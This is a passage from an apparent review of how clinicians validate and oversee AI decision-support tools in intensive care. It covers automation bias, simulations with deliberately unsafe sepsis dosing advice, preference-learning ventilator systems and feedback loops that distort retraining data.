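Theilen and colleagues found a similar association with experience. Respondents who already knew or had used AI applications had lower odds of rejecting a system whose logic they could not reproduce (odds ratio 0.4, 95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.8). They were also less worried that inaccurate results would mislead them. Experience may have reassured them, or people already comfortable with AI may have been more likely to seek it out.

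The evidence from TREWS has the same limitation. Clinicians who had recently responded to another alert dismissed fewer alerts, but they may have viewed the system more favourably from the start. Clinicians may well trust a tool more after seeing its developers act on their feedback, as the TREWS developers did. But *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* interviewed people who already used the system, so it cannot measure how much their trust had risen.

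None of these surveys or interviews can test the claim, because none questioned the same clinicians before and after they helped to validate a model. Van der Meijden cites a before-and-after study by Romero-Brufau and colleagues (2020) in which physicians were less excited about AI decision support after its introduction than before (P < 0.01). That study concerned the use of a tool, not its validation, and measured excitement rather than trust, but it gives some reason to doubt that contact with a model necessarily makes clinicians more positive about it.

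Lower trust can also be a good result if it better matches the model's performance. Suppose nurses expect 70% of a model's sepsis alerts to be correct, then review 100 alerts, find that 20 are correct and lower their expectation to 20%. Their trust now matches the model's performance. Researchers could measure this change by asking clinicians to estimate the model's positive predictive value before and after a review, then comparing both estimates with the true figure. A second group could read the results without reviewing any alerts, to show whether reviewing alerts has an effect beyond teaching clinicians how accurate the model is.

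## Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

Much human-in-the-loop validation depends on clinicians noticing when a model is wrong. Hospitals rely on this when they have a doctor approve each recommendation, and developers rely on it when they treat a confirmed alert as correct. Clinicians won't reliably notice errors if they have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

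Researchers can test whether clinicians catch wrong advice by deliberately giving them some and counting how often they reject it. They can't do this with real patients, so nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulations.

### Two rates instead of one

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires separate rates for right and wrong advice. In a hypothetical example, two doctors each receive 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong.

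| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 78 of 80 (98%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Overall agreement with the model | 80% | 80% |

Both doctors agree with the model 80% of the time, but Doctor A catches nearly all of its errors, while Doctor B catches hardly any. We would expect results like Doctor B's from someone who accepts four in five recommendations without reading them.

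To see whether advice changed a decision, researchers also need the doctor's own plan from before she saw it, which the bacteraemia simulation did not record. For a drug dose, they can then calculate how far the advice moved her:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

If a clinician plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the model recommends 300 and she settles on 150, she has moved 50 ml of the 200 ml towards the recommendation, so the influence is 0.25. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she followed it completely.

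### What the AI Clinician recommends

The main intensive care experiments come from Imperial College London, where researchers developed the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning model for treating sepsis. In the traditional treatment for low blood pressure in sepsis, as described in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) above 65 mmHg, give fluids until more fluid brings no improvement, and start vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors, and the AI Clinician recommends a dose of each.

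*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) explains how the model works. The developers took the records of 17,083 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC database, and split each stay into four-hour blocks. Software grouped blocks with similar patient values into 750 "states". For each state, the model learned which doses led to the best results, judged by whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. It could learn only from doses that past doctors had chosen. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* reports that critics found early models of this kind recommended nonsensical actions and undertreated the sickest patients, and that no sepsis treatment recommender had reached routine practice.

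To test whether doctors catch unsafe advice, researchers must first define "unsafe", which is difficult when experts disagree about the best dose. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards that most doctors would recognise. Two of the hazards use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

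| Patient | Hazardous treatment | How often past doctors gave it to such patients |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | The maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | The maximum fluid dose | 37.4% |

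Doctors had apparently made the "hazardous" choice in the past for more than half of the patients with very low blood pressure. Some of these choices were probably mistakes, but Festor and colleagues also suggest that doctors tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The rules can identify suspicious doses but can't prove that a particular dose was wrong.

The researchers then retrained the model with a penalty for each hazard. The retrained version recommended a hazardous treatment at 1.9% of the decision points, compared with 2.2% for the doctors in the records. Someone would still have to catch the model's remaining hazardous recommendations.

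### How far advice moves a dose

Nagendran and colleagues tested how the AI Clinician's recommendations affected the doses chosen by 86 intensive care doctors (31 senior, 42 intermediate and 13 junior). Each doctor saw 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice, and set the doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. For the other 12 patients, the screen showed the patient's data either alone or with one of three additions: a plot of the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the doses the AI Clinician recommended, or those recommended doses with an explanation. The explanation listed the five variables on which the patient was most typical of his or her state.

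Different doctors saw the same patient's data alone or with different additions, so the researchers could compare the doses they chose with and without the additions.

| Added information | Difference in fluid (ml per hour) | Difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (P = 0.872) | 0.04 (P = 0.201) |
| AI Clinician's doses | 90 (P = 0.002) | 0.05 (P = 0.010) |
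| AI Clinician's doses, explained | 85 (P = 0.007) | 0.05 (P = 0.002) |

These figures count a difference in either direction as positive, so chance variation between doctors would produce a figure above zero even if the information had no effect. That is why a difference of 70 ml can be far from statistically significant. The AI Clinician's advice did change the doses, and explaining it made no clear difference. Nagendran and colleagues also conclude that the AI had more influence than other doctors' doses, but that is less certain, because a plot of many doses is harder to follow than a single number and the format may have mattered more than the source.

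Doctors' doses varied less when the recommended dose was lower than what they chose unaided, and more when it was higher. Presumably some doctors followed the higher recommendation while others stayed near their usual dose.

How closely doctors followed the AI's advice was not significantly associated with their attitude to AI or with their rating of its explanations, which averaged about two out of five. A survey in which doctors call explanations useful therefore doesn't show that explanations change their decisions.

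The experiment measured how much the advice influenced doctors but didn't separate right advice from wrong, so it can't show whether they relied on it appropriately. A shift of 90 ml an hour could have helped some of these patients and harmed others.

### Six patients in a simulation suite

The same research group later tested unsafe advice in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025). In a simulated intensive care room, 38 intensive care physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis. They could examine a mannequin, read a paper chart and a handover note, watch a working monitor and question the bedside nurse, a member of the research team.

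After assessing each patient, the physician set the fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour and said whether she wanted a second opinion from a senior colleague. A large screen then showed the AI's recommendation with four explanations. The physician set the doses again, could again ask for a second opinion, and said whether she would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

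The researchers invented all the recommendations. Each physician saw six, of which four were safe and two were unsafe (extreme underdoses or overdoses). One unsafe recommendation sharply increased the vasopressor for a patient with leaking, infected heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. Doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. The recommendation for the first patient was always safe, to establish some trust, and the researchers told participants that the AI had done well on past records but had not been tested on current patients.

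The counts below are worked back from the published percentages.

| Advice | Physician would stop it | Physician would let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 63 (83%) | 13 (17%) | 76 |
| Safe | 44 (29%) | 108 (71%) | 152 |
| Total | 107 | 121 | 228 |

The physicians clearly distinguished safe advice from dangerous advice, though the overall acceptance rate of 53% doesn't show this. But they let through about one dangerous recommendation in six, even though the errors were extreme and the physicians were under no time pressure. The 29% rejection rate for safe advice is harder to judge, because "safe" meant only that the dose was not dangerous, and a physician could reasonably prefer another one. Before seeing any advice, the physicians had prescribed widely different doses for the same patient.

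The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 92% of clinicians rejecting unsafe advice. That figure also counts physicians who would have let the advice through but asked for a second opinion, on the assumption that a senior colleague would probably have stopped it. About seven of the 13 missed recommendations fall into this group. However, the physicians had asked for a second opinion in 40% of trials before they saw any advice. At that rate, they would have asked for one in about five of the 13 cases even if they had noticed nothing wrong with the AI.

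Clinicians were somewhat more cautious after unsafe advice, requesting a second opinion more often (57%) than after safe advice (36%). Juniors asked much more often than seniors (70% against 28%), which matters on night shifts when no senior doctor is nearby.

Physicians changed at least one dose in 105 of the 228 trials (46%) after seeing the recommendation. Fluid doses changed by an average of 80 ml an hour after safe advice and 40 ml an hour after unsafe advice, while vasopressor doses changed by 0.01 micrograms per kg per minute after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. The influence score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, but an extreme recommendation is further from the physician's first dose, so even a small influence can change her dose substantially. A physician can therefore refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose and still move her own prescription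 towards it. Physicians who changed their doses most tended to ask for a second opinion, which offers some protection.

### The nurse's challenge

Each physician received two unsafe recommendations. For one of them, after the physician had said whether she would stop it, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change her mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. The other 36 (95%) kept to their decision.

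Two people are too few for a reliable estimate, and a script is a weak imitation of an experienced nurse who has looked after the patient all day. The result still matters because doctors in a real unit rarely assess a model's advice alone. A colleague can weaken the doctor's check on the model by trusting the tool, or strengthen it by being sceptical. The researchers think a short briefing on the system's benefits, limits and legal position might have prevented the two reversals, but they did not test one.

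### Where the doctors looked

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses during the simulation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results from the 19 of 38 physicians for whom the equipment worked. Because both papers describe the same experiment, the second does not independently confirm the first. The computer study with 86 doctors was a separate experiment, although some doctors may have taken part in both.

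Developers often hope that explanations will help doctors reject bad advice. If a model recommended a strange dose, the doctor would read the explanation, find it unconvincing and overrule the model. If explanations work this way, doctors would look longer at them when the advice is unsafe.

The physicians looked more at the AI screen as a whole when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, though this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute almost all the extra attention to the recommendation itself. But if the averages are per explanation, as they appear to be, the four explanations together account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations. With only 19 physicians, the study was too small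 to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations.

For each patient, the researchers also used the same explanations whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so physicians could not learn from them what was wrong with the unsafe dose. The results therefore do not show whether better explanations would have helped physicians catch the error.

Physicians also didn't look at the chart, the monitor or the patient significantly more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They may have remembered enough from their first assessment to see that the dose was wrong. That would be enough to catch an extreme overdose, but a doctor might only notice a subtler error by rechecking a recent laboratory result.

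### Deliberately biased models

The largest of these experiments concerned diagnosis and took place outside intensive care. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published it in JAMA in 2023. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, written by Malcom and Smith for the University of Michigan, describes it. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who care for patients on general wards. According to The Hospitalist, they came from 13 US states, and each viewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure between April 2022 and January 2023.

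For each patient, participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

Some predictions came from reasonably accurate models, and others came from models the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

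| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 73% |
| Sound predictions | +2.9 | 76% |
| Sound predictions with heatmaps | +4.4 | 77% |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | 62% |

A biased prediction did about four times as much harm as a sound prediction did good, so a hospital using such a tool without heatmaps would need roughly four sound predictions to offset each biased one.

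Heatmaps did not undo the harm, even when they showed that the model was relying on something irrelevant. For the model biased by age, the heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density. To recognise the fault, a clinician would have to realise that the model was inferring the patient's age from bone density and basing its diagnosis on age. Jabbour points out that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. A plain statement such as "this prediction depends mainly on age" might have worked better than a heatmap.

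Wrong advice has also lowered performance in experiments in other specialties. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
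|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Comparing readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones exaggerates the harm, because right suggestions help the reader. Unaided readings would have been a better baseline.

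*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy below that baseline. The review also reports that people defer to a model more when its output is harder to check. This may explain part of the difference between the radiologists and the Imperial physicians. An extreme vasopressor dose conflicts with a number on the monitor, but a wrong mammogram category may differ only slightly from the right one.

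Language models carry the same risk. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), suggested diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased answers removed much of that gain. This is a problem for a hospital that introduces such a tool to support junior doctors, who have the most to gain from it but may also be the least able to spot its mistakes.

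### The case against relying on vigilance

*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues that clinicians' vigilance is too unreliable to make AI safe, and proposes designing systems that support that vigilance. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), people pay less attention to a system that is rarely wrong (vigilance decrement), examine an output less closely when it matches what they already suspected, and depend more on automation when they are busy.

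Vigilance decrement makes validation harder because clinicians may check a better model less carefully. A doctor soon learns to read every recommendation carefully when one in three is wrong, as in the Imperial simulation. But if only one in a thousand is wrong, she may approve hundreds without finding a fault, and she is likely to become less careful as she does.

Disagreeing with an AI tool also means extra work and legal risk for a doctor. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless when an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To overrule the tool, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and accept liability if the tool was right. Accepting its advice may expose the patient to unnecessary care but is easier to defend. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinician oversight therefore shifts responsibility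 for safety from developers to doctors. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) similarly argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce oversight to a cursory approval.

Physicians stopped 83% of unsafe advice, which shows that they can catch extreme errors when errors are common and they have several minutes for each decision. This does not refute the critics' argument, which is about rare errors over months of routine use, conditions that a one-hour experiment cannot reproduce.

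Some critics want to improve the conditions for oversight rather than abandon it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who say meaningful oversight requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The Imperial physicians had the last three, which many night shifts do not offer. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports a proposal by a scholar named Price that hospitals give clinicians clear and limited oversight duties now, while regulators work towards AI that is safe without constant supervision. That goal seems more realistic for a tool whose answers can be checked than for one that recommends sepsis doses, on which experts still disagree.

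### Second readers, early commitment and uncertainty

Hospitals could catch more unsafe recommendations by having a second doctor review them. Two doctors who each caught 83% independently would together catch 97%, but doctors with similar training who see the same chart and recommendation will tend to miss the same errors. The simulation recorded requests for a second opinion but not what a senior colleague would have said, and seniors were not significantly better than juniors at stopping unsafe advice. A second doctor also helps only if someone asks for one, and in about six of the 76 unsafe trials, the physician neither stopped the advice nor requested help.

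The AI can also be the second reader. The clinician decides first, and the software issues an alert only if it finds a possible mistake. People interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* preferred AI that checked their work in the background to AI that needed constant watching. If the software misses an error, the patient is no worse off than without it, as long as clinicians don't become careless because they expect it to catch everything. This is a good argument for the design, but interviews can't show that it prevents harm.

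In a related approach, clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the advice. They can then compare the two, and researchers can measure how much the advice changes their judgement. The Imperial physicians all did this, which may have helped them reject unsafe doses, but the experiment can't show how much it helped because nobody saw the advice first. The clinicians who predicted deterioration from PDFs also answered before seeing the model's probabilities, again without a comparison group.

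Writing down a dose first could also make doctors defend it against good advice as firmly as against bad. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* suggests that a second opinion may fail to influence experts who have already made up their minds. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to report both rates of appropriate reliance, because a procedure that makes doctors reject all advice would also make them reject more wrong advice.

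Some newer tools offer advice while the clinician is still thinking. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a randomised simulation, physicians received suggestions while they were still questioning the patient. The study reports a sign of overreliance, which is a reason to test the effect of timing by giving the same advice either before or after clinicians commit to a judgement.

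A model can also display the uncertainty of its advice. In the computer study, the AI Clinician recommended a single dose with no range, and the simulation presented safe and unsafe advice with equal confidence. Marking doubtful recommendations would show doctors where to concentrate, much as COMPOSER labels some patients "indeterminate". However, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes the effects of uncertainty estimates and similar aids as inconsistent across studies.

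One reason may be that doctors check the model's advice less carefully when its confidence is high. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the model marks 20 as uncertain, including six of the wrong ones. If, with these marks, doctors catch 95% of the marked errors but only 60% of the others, they catch about eight in total, roughly the same as if they had caught 83% of errors in both groups. A model can also have high confidence in a wrong prediction, as the one that predicted pneumonia from age probably would have for a patient of 85.

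Explanations have the weakest evidence of these aids. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this increase was not significant.

### From the simulation suite to a working unit

Several features of the Imperial simulation probably made errors easier to catch than they would be in practice. The wrong doses were extreme, and the physicians knew that researchers were watching them. The physicians also had no other patients and took an average of 5.4 minutes per case, while a doctor in a real unit might read the same recommendation quickly between other tasks.

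Other features of the simulation made the task harder or less natural. Intensive care doctors usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output and let the nurse adjust the doses to reach it, so they are not used to prescribing an exact hourly dose. A real patient also responds to treatment. If a vasopressor dose is too high, the blood pressure rises, an alarm sounds and the nurse can turn the dose down within minutes. The simulation did not include this second chance to catch an error, although monitoring offers less protection against slow harm, such as fluid building up over several days.

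The share of stopped recommendations that are unsafe depends on how often the model gives unsafe advice. In the simulation, 63 of the 107 recommendations that physicians stopped were unsafe, or 59%. If only 2% of a model's recommendations were unsafe, close to the rate for the retrained AI Clinician, and physicians stopped the same shares of safe and unsafe advice as in the simulation, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. Fewer than 6% of the stopped recommendations would be unsafe. Developers who treated every stopped recommendation as a model error would mostly be correcting safe advice.

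A hospital could measure both rates in practice without giving anyone deliberately bad advice. The software would store the doctor's first plan, the model's recommendation and the final dose, and independent doctors would later judge the recommendations without knowing which ones the treating doctor had accepted. They would have to review accepted advice too, because it would contain the errors that nobody noticed. If 2% of recommendations were unsafe, it would take about 3,800 recommendations to match the 76 unsafe trials in the simulation. A unit with five patients on the system, each receiving a recommendation every four hours, would need about four months to collect them. Software could select the most suspicious doses for review using rules like the four hazards, along with a random sample of the rest, as in a silent trial.

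## Using clinicians' corrections to change the model

Suppose an intensive care doctor rejects a model's advice to raise the pressure on a patient's ventilator. The hospital could store her answer without changing the model, or it could change the threshold at which the model gives such advice. It could also retrain the model with her answer as a new label. Or the system could learn that she prefers small adjustments and use this in its next recommendation.

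| Use of the correction | What changes | Furthest stage in the intensive care studies discussed here |
|---|---|---|
| Recording it | Nothing in the model | Live, in 13 hospitals that used a ventilation alert |
| Adjusting a threshold | Which predictions trigger an alert | Live for monitor alarms, only proposed for models |
| Retraining | What the model predicts | Stored data, apart from an early paediatric prototype |
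| Learning preferences | Which option the system recommends | Stored data |

Recorded feedback can improve a tool without retraining. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how the Sepsis Watch team at Duke collected comments through interviews, group discussions and a form in the software. But developers can't always work out from complaints what to build instead. *Tempo* (2025) describes a hospital sepsis alert that clinicians found redundant because it mostly flagged patients whom staff were already monitoring or treating. The developers built a new model that predicted sepsis earlier, but clinicians liked it less and changed treatment less often, perhaps because the patients still looked stable and staff had no agreed response to the alert.

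Changing a threshold is simple and easy to reverse. The Alarm Advisor software let nurses in a working unit do this for monitor alarms. *An explainable streaming early identification model for early neurological deterioration* (2026) suggests regularly recalculating its model's threshold from recent local cases, but the researchers have not tested this prospectively. A new threshold can't correct errors in how a model ranks patients by risk. If a model overestimates the risk of sepsis after heart surgery, raising the threshold for everyone removes some of the resulting false alerts but also silences correct alerts for other patients.

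### Retraining after launch

*Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* (2008) describes the paediatric prototype, which collected vital signs and clinicians' annotations at the bedside and used them to build alarm algorithms for individual patients in real time. It collected 196 hours of measurements, equal to about eight days of monitoring one bed. Clinicians were supplying labels for new algorithms rather than correcting a model already in use.

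In a more recent example from emergency care, *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (2025) describes a model for detecting bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Staff in Oslo sent scans to the software, which outlined any bleeding it found and estimated its volume. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, radiologists labelled the scans and corrected the outlines, and the developers used these corrections to retrain the model in near real time. The guide credits this process with improving the model, but advises against retraining without human supervision.

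Corrections to a model's reading of a scan are relatively safe to learn from, because the prediction doesn't change whether the image shows bleeding. In intensive care, a prediction of deterioration can lead to treatment that prevents it, so a correct prediction can look wrong. None of the studies discussed here reports the accuracy of an intensive care model before and after retraining on clinicians' corrections.

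Developers more often retrain models on recorded outcomes than on clinicians' corrections. A model at the University of California San Diego that predicts the need for a ventilator is set to be retrained if its AUROC falls below 0.85. After a month of live use the AUROC was 0.908, so retraining had not been triggered. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) simulated six years of predictions in emergency triage. The average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three.

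Comparing published figures for two versions of a model can exaggerate the effect of an update. *From Algorithm to Bedside* gives an AUROC of 0.63 for the original Epic Sepsis Model at one academic centre, while Wong and colleagues found values between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second version in four health systems. The studies covered different patients, so the gap between these figures does not measure how much the model improved. A fair comparison would require running both versions on the same patients.

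### A ventilator system that learns preferences

*Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that recommends ventilator settings and adapts to the clinician using it. The system uses several language-model modules, each with its own task, and safety checks based on fixed rules.

A bandit is a program that repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and learns from the result of each choice. A contextual bandit also bases each choice on the current situation, such as the patient's condition and ventilator settings. Unlike the reinforcement learning behind the AI Clinician, it does not plan a sequence of treatments towards a distant outcome such as survival.

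In this system, the 12 arms represent clinicians' preferences rather than ventilator settings. They include making small cautious changes or larger ones, giving priority to oxygen levels, lung protection or weaning, and waiting when the data are insufficient. Each adjustment follows a cycle:

1. **Proposal.** The software summarises the patient's condition, sets a goal and decides whether to change anything. If so, it proposes a few new settings, taking the clinician's known preferences into account.
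2. **Safety check.** Fixed rules check that the settings are safe and compatible with the ventilator and its mode.
3. **Choice.** The clinician accepts or rejects the proposal. After a rejection, she gives her reason and names the settings at issue, and the software redoes only the affected part of the plan. This can continue up to a maximum number of rounds.
4. **Update.** When she accepts a proposal, the system uses the final settings and the history of the exchange to update her preferences for the next cycle.

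Li and colleagues tested the system on stored data from several intensive care units, with 1,309 patient records and 7,447 entries of ventilator settings. They measured how closely its recommendations matched the next settings that staff chose. Experts also rated its output in 100 cycles. The table gives the results with GPT-5.2 as the language model.

| Version | Mean squared error against recorded settings | Overall expert rating (1–5) |
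|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.343 | 2.63 |
| Full system | 0.102 | 4.11 |
| Full system without preferences | 0.128 | 3.89 |
| Full system without ventilator waveforms | 0.145 | 3.62 |

Preference learning accounts for a small part of the improvement. Without it, the reduction in error shrinks by about 11% and the gain in ratings by 15%.

The researchers also measured regret, the number of proposals a clinician rejected before accepting one. Regret tended to fall over the 100 cycles, but all of them came from a single clinician. She may have become used to the system, or the later cases may have been easier. The paper does not report how many experts gave the ratings or what formula updates the preferences.

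A low error against recorded settings means the system imitates past staff well, including any mistakes they made. No patient received its recommendations, so the test can't show how anyone's lungs would have responded. With smaller language models on a local computer, a cycle took an average of 305 seconds, which could be too slow. Up to 7% of cycles failed to finish.

Acceptance is also an unreliable sign of preference. In the Imperial College simulation, physicians let through 17% of unsafe recommendations, and a system like this one would learn from each of those as if the physician had preferred it. A tired doctor may accept a third proposal just to finish the task. The system also updates only after an acceptance, so it would miss the strongest disagreements, in which a doctor rejects every proposal.

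Other work on preferences is also at an early stage. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses clinical notes to learn what a sepsis treatment model should aim for, but only with stored public data. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a proposal from outside intensive care, would use clinicians' rejections to improve recommendations and to estimate each clinician's ability, which supervisors could see on a dashboard. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns against judging competence from response times or correction style, because both also depend on fatigue and case difficulty. This warning applies strongly in intensive care, where the most experienced doctors may see the hardest patients and have the best reasons to overrule a model.

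### A fluid model that starts from the doctor's dose

In *Optimal Sepsis Patient Treatment using Human-in-the-loop Artificial Intelligence* (Gupta, Lash and Nachimuthu, 2020), the doctor's input changes the recommendation but not the model. The doctor enters the planned amounts of several intravenous fluids, and the software looks for amounts that give a lower predicted risk of death.

It uses two neural networks. One predicts the risk of death from the patient's age, sex, measurements and fluids. The other estimates how a change in fluids would alter the measurements, such as blood pressure. The software then adjusts the fluids to minimise the predicted risk, subject to a limit:

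sum of |recommended amount − doctor's amount| ≤ budget

Each amount is first scaled to a range of 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.3, the software could raise one fluid by 0.2 and lower another by 0.1. Gupta and colleagues suggest a smaller budget for experienced doctors, which would keep the recommendation closer to the doctors' own plan.

The researchers used 1,122 hospital visits by adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III and kept 10% of them for testing. At a budget of 1, the model's average predicted risk of death fell from 0.46 to 0.37. They report an average relative improvement of about 22% in this predicted risk, and they write in their abstract that the model "can reduce mortality by 22%". But no patient received the recommended fluids, so the researchers did not observe any effect on actual deaths.

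The estimate is doubtful. The average predicted risk was 0.46, but only about a fifth of the test patients died. The model also used measurements averaged over the whole visit, which a doctor choosing the first fluids would not have. It left out vasopressors and antibiotics, so its estimate of the fluids' effect may include some of the effects of those drugs.

To test the software with poor input, the researchers replaced the doctors' amounts with small random ones, between 0 and 0.1 on the scale. The predicted risk of death was higher than when the software started from the doctors' amounts, but the gap narrowed as the budget grew. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the method benefits from a doctor's input but also works well with poor input.

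A small budget keeps the software close to the doctor's plan whether the plan is good or bad, while a large budget lets it correct a bad plan but gives the doctor less control. The test covered only random low doses, not other kinds of error, such as a tired doctor ordering a large overdose. It also used the same model to recommend corrections and to evaluate whether they were improvements.

### When successful treatment makes the model look wrong

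In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe two ways a model can distort the data used to test and retrain it. One is a negative feedback loop, in which treatment prevents the predicted event, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert. Without treatment 40 of them would deteriorate, but staff treat all 100 and save half of the 40.

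| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 100 | 100 |
| Patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

The hospital records only 20 events, so the alert's positive predictive value seems to be 20% instead of 40%. If developers retrain the model on these records without accounting for treatment, it will estimate such patients' risk at 20%. With an alert threshold of 30%, the retrained model no longer flags them. Unless staff notice the danger themselves, the number who deteriorate will return to 40 in every 100. The next retraining may then bring the alerts back.

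Effective treatment makes the model appear worse. If staff had saved all 40 patients, every alert would have looked false. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) uses the term "naive model replacement" for training a new model on data that interventions based on the old model have changed.

A positive feedback loop makes a prediction come true. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hypothetical model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient goes without it and dies. After several years of such decisions, a retrained model predicts 0% survival for similar patients. ECMO may have improved, but the records can't show this because none of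 these patients received it.

A 2023 simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, described in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, suggests that the damage could be large. In simulated intensive care settings, with sensitivity fixed at 90%, a mortality model's specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. Specificity fell by 8% to 15% when the mortality model was built after a separate kidney injury model had been launched, so using one model can make the data less reliable for building another. The loss depended on how often clinicians followed the model and how well treatment worked, which hospitals rarely know in advance.

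### When a dismissal becomes a label

Using dismissals as negative labels causes a similar problem, even when nobody treats the patient. A dismissal records a clinician's opinion at one moment, but retraining uses it as proof that the patient was well.

In the TREWS data, clinicians dismissed alerts in 2,215 of the 8,033 flagged encounters in which the later search found sepsis. If developers had labelled every dismissal "no sepsis", they would have mislabelled 28% of the sepsis cases that the system had flagged. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients with few typical signs, so a model retrained on these labels would probably become worse at recognising unusual sepsis, where an alert could help most.

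Missing answers are even less suitable as negative labels. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes the low acknowledgement rate for Epic alerts at one health system as much to fatigue and workload as to the model's failures.

Some proposals use clinicians' responses to alerts as labels. *An agentic AI- and n8n automation-powered maternal care framework* puts "Acknowledge" and "False Alarm" buttons in alert emails and treats the answer as ground truth. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* recommends accept-or-override dashboards that turn false alerts into training data. These designs save clinicians time, but like other alert logs, the responses don't show whether anyone examined the patient.

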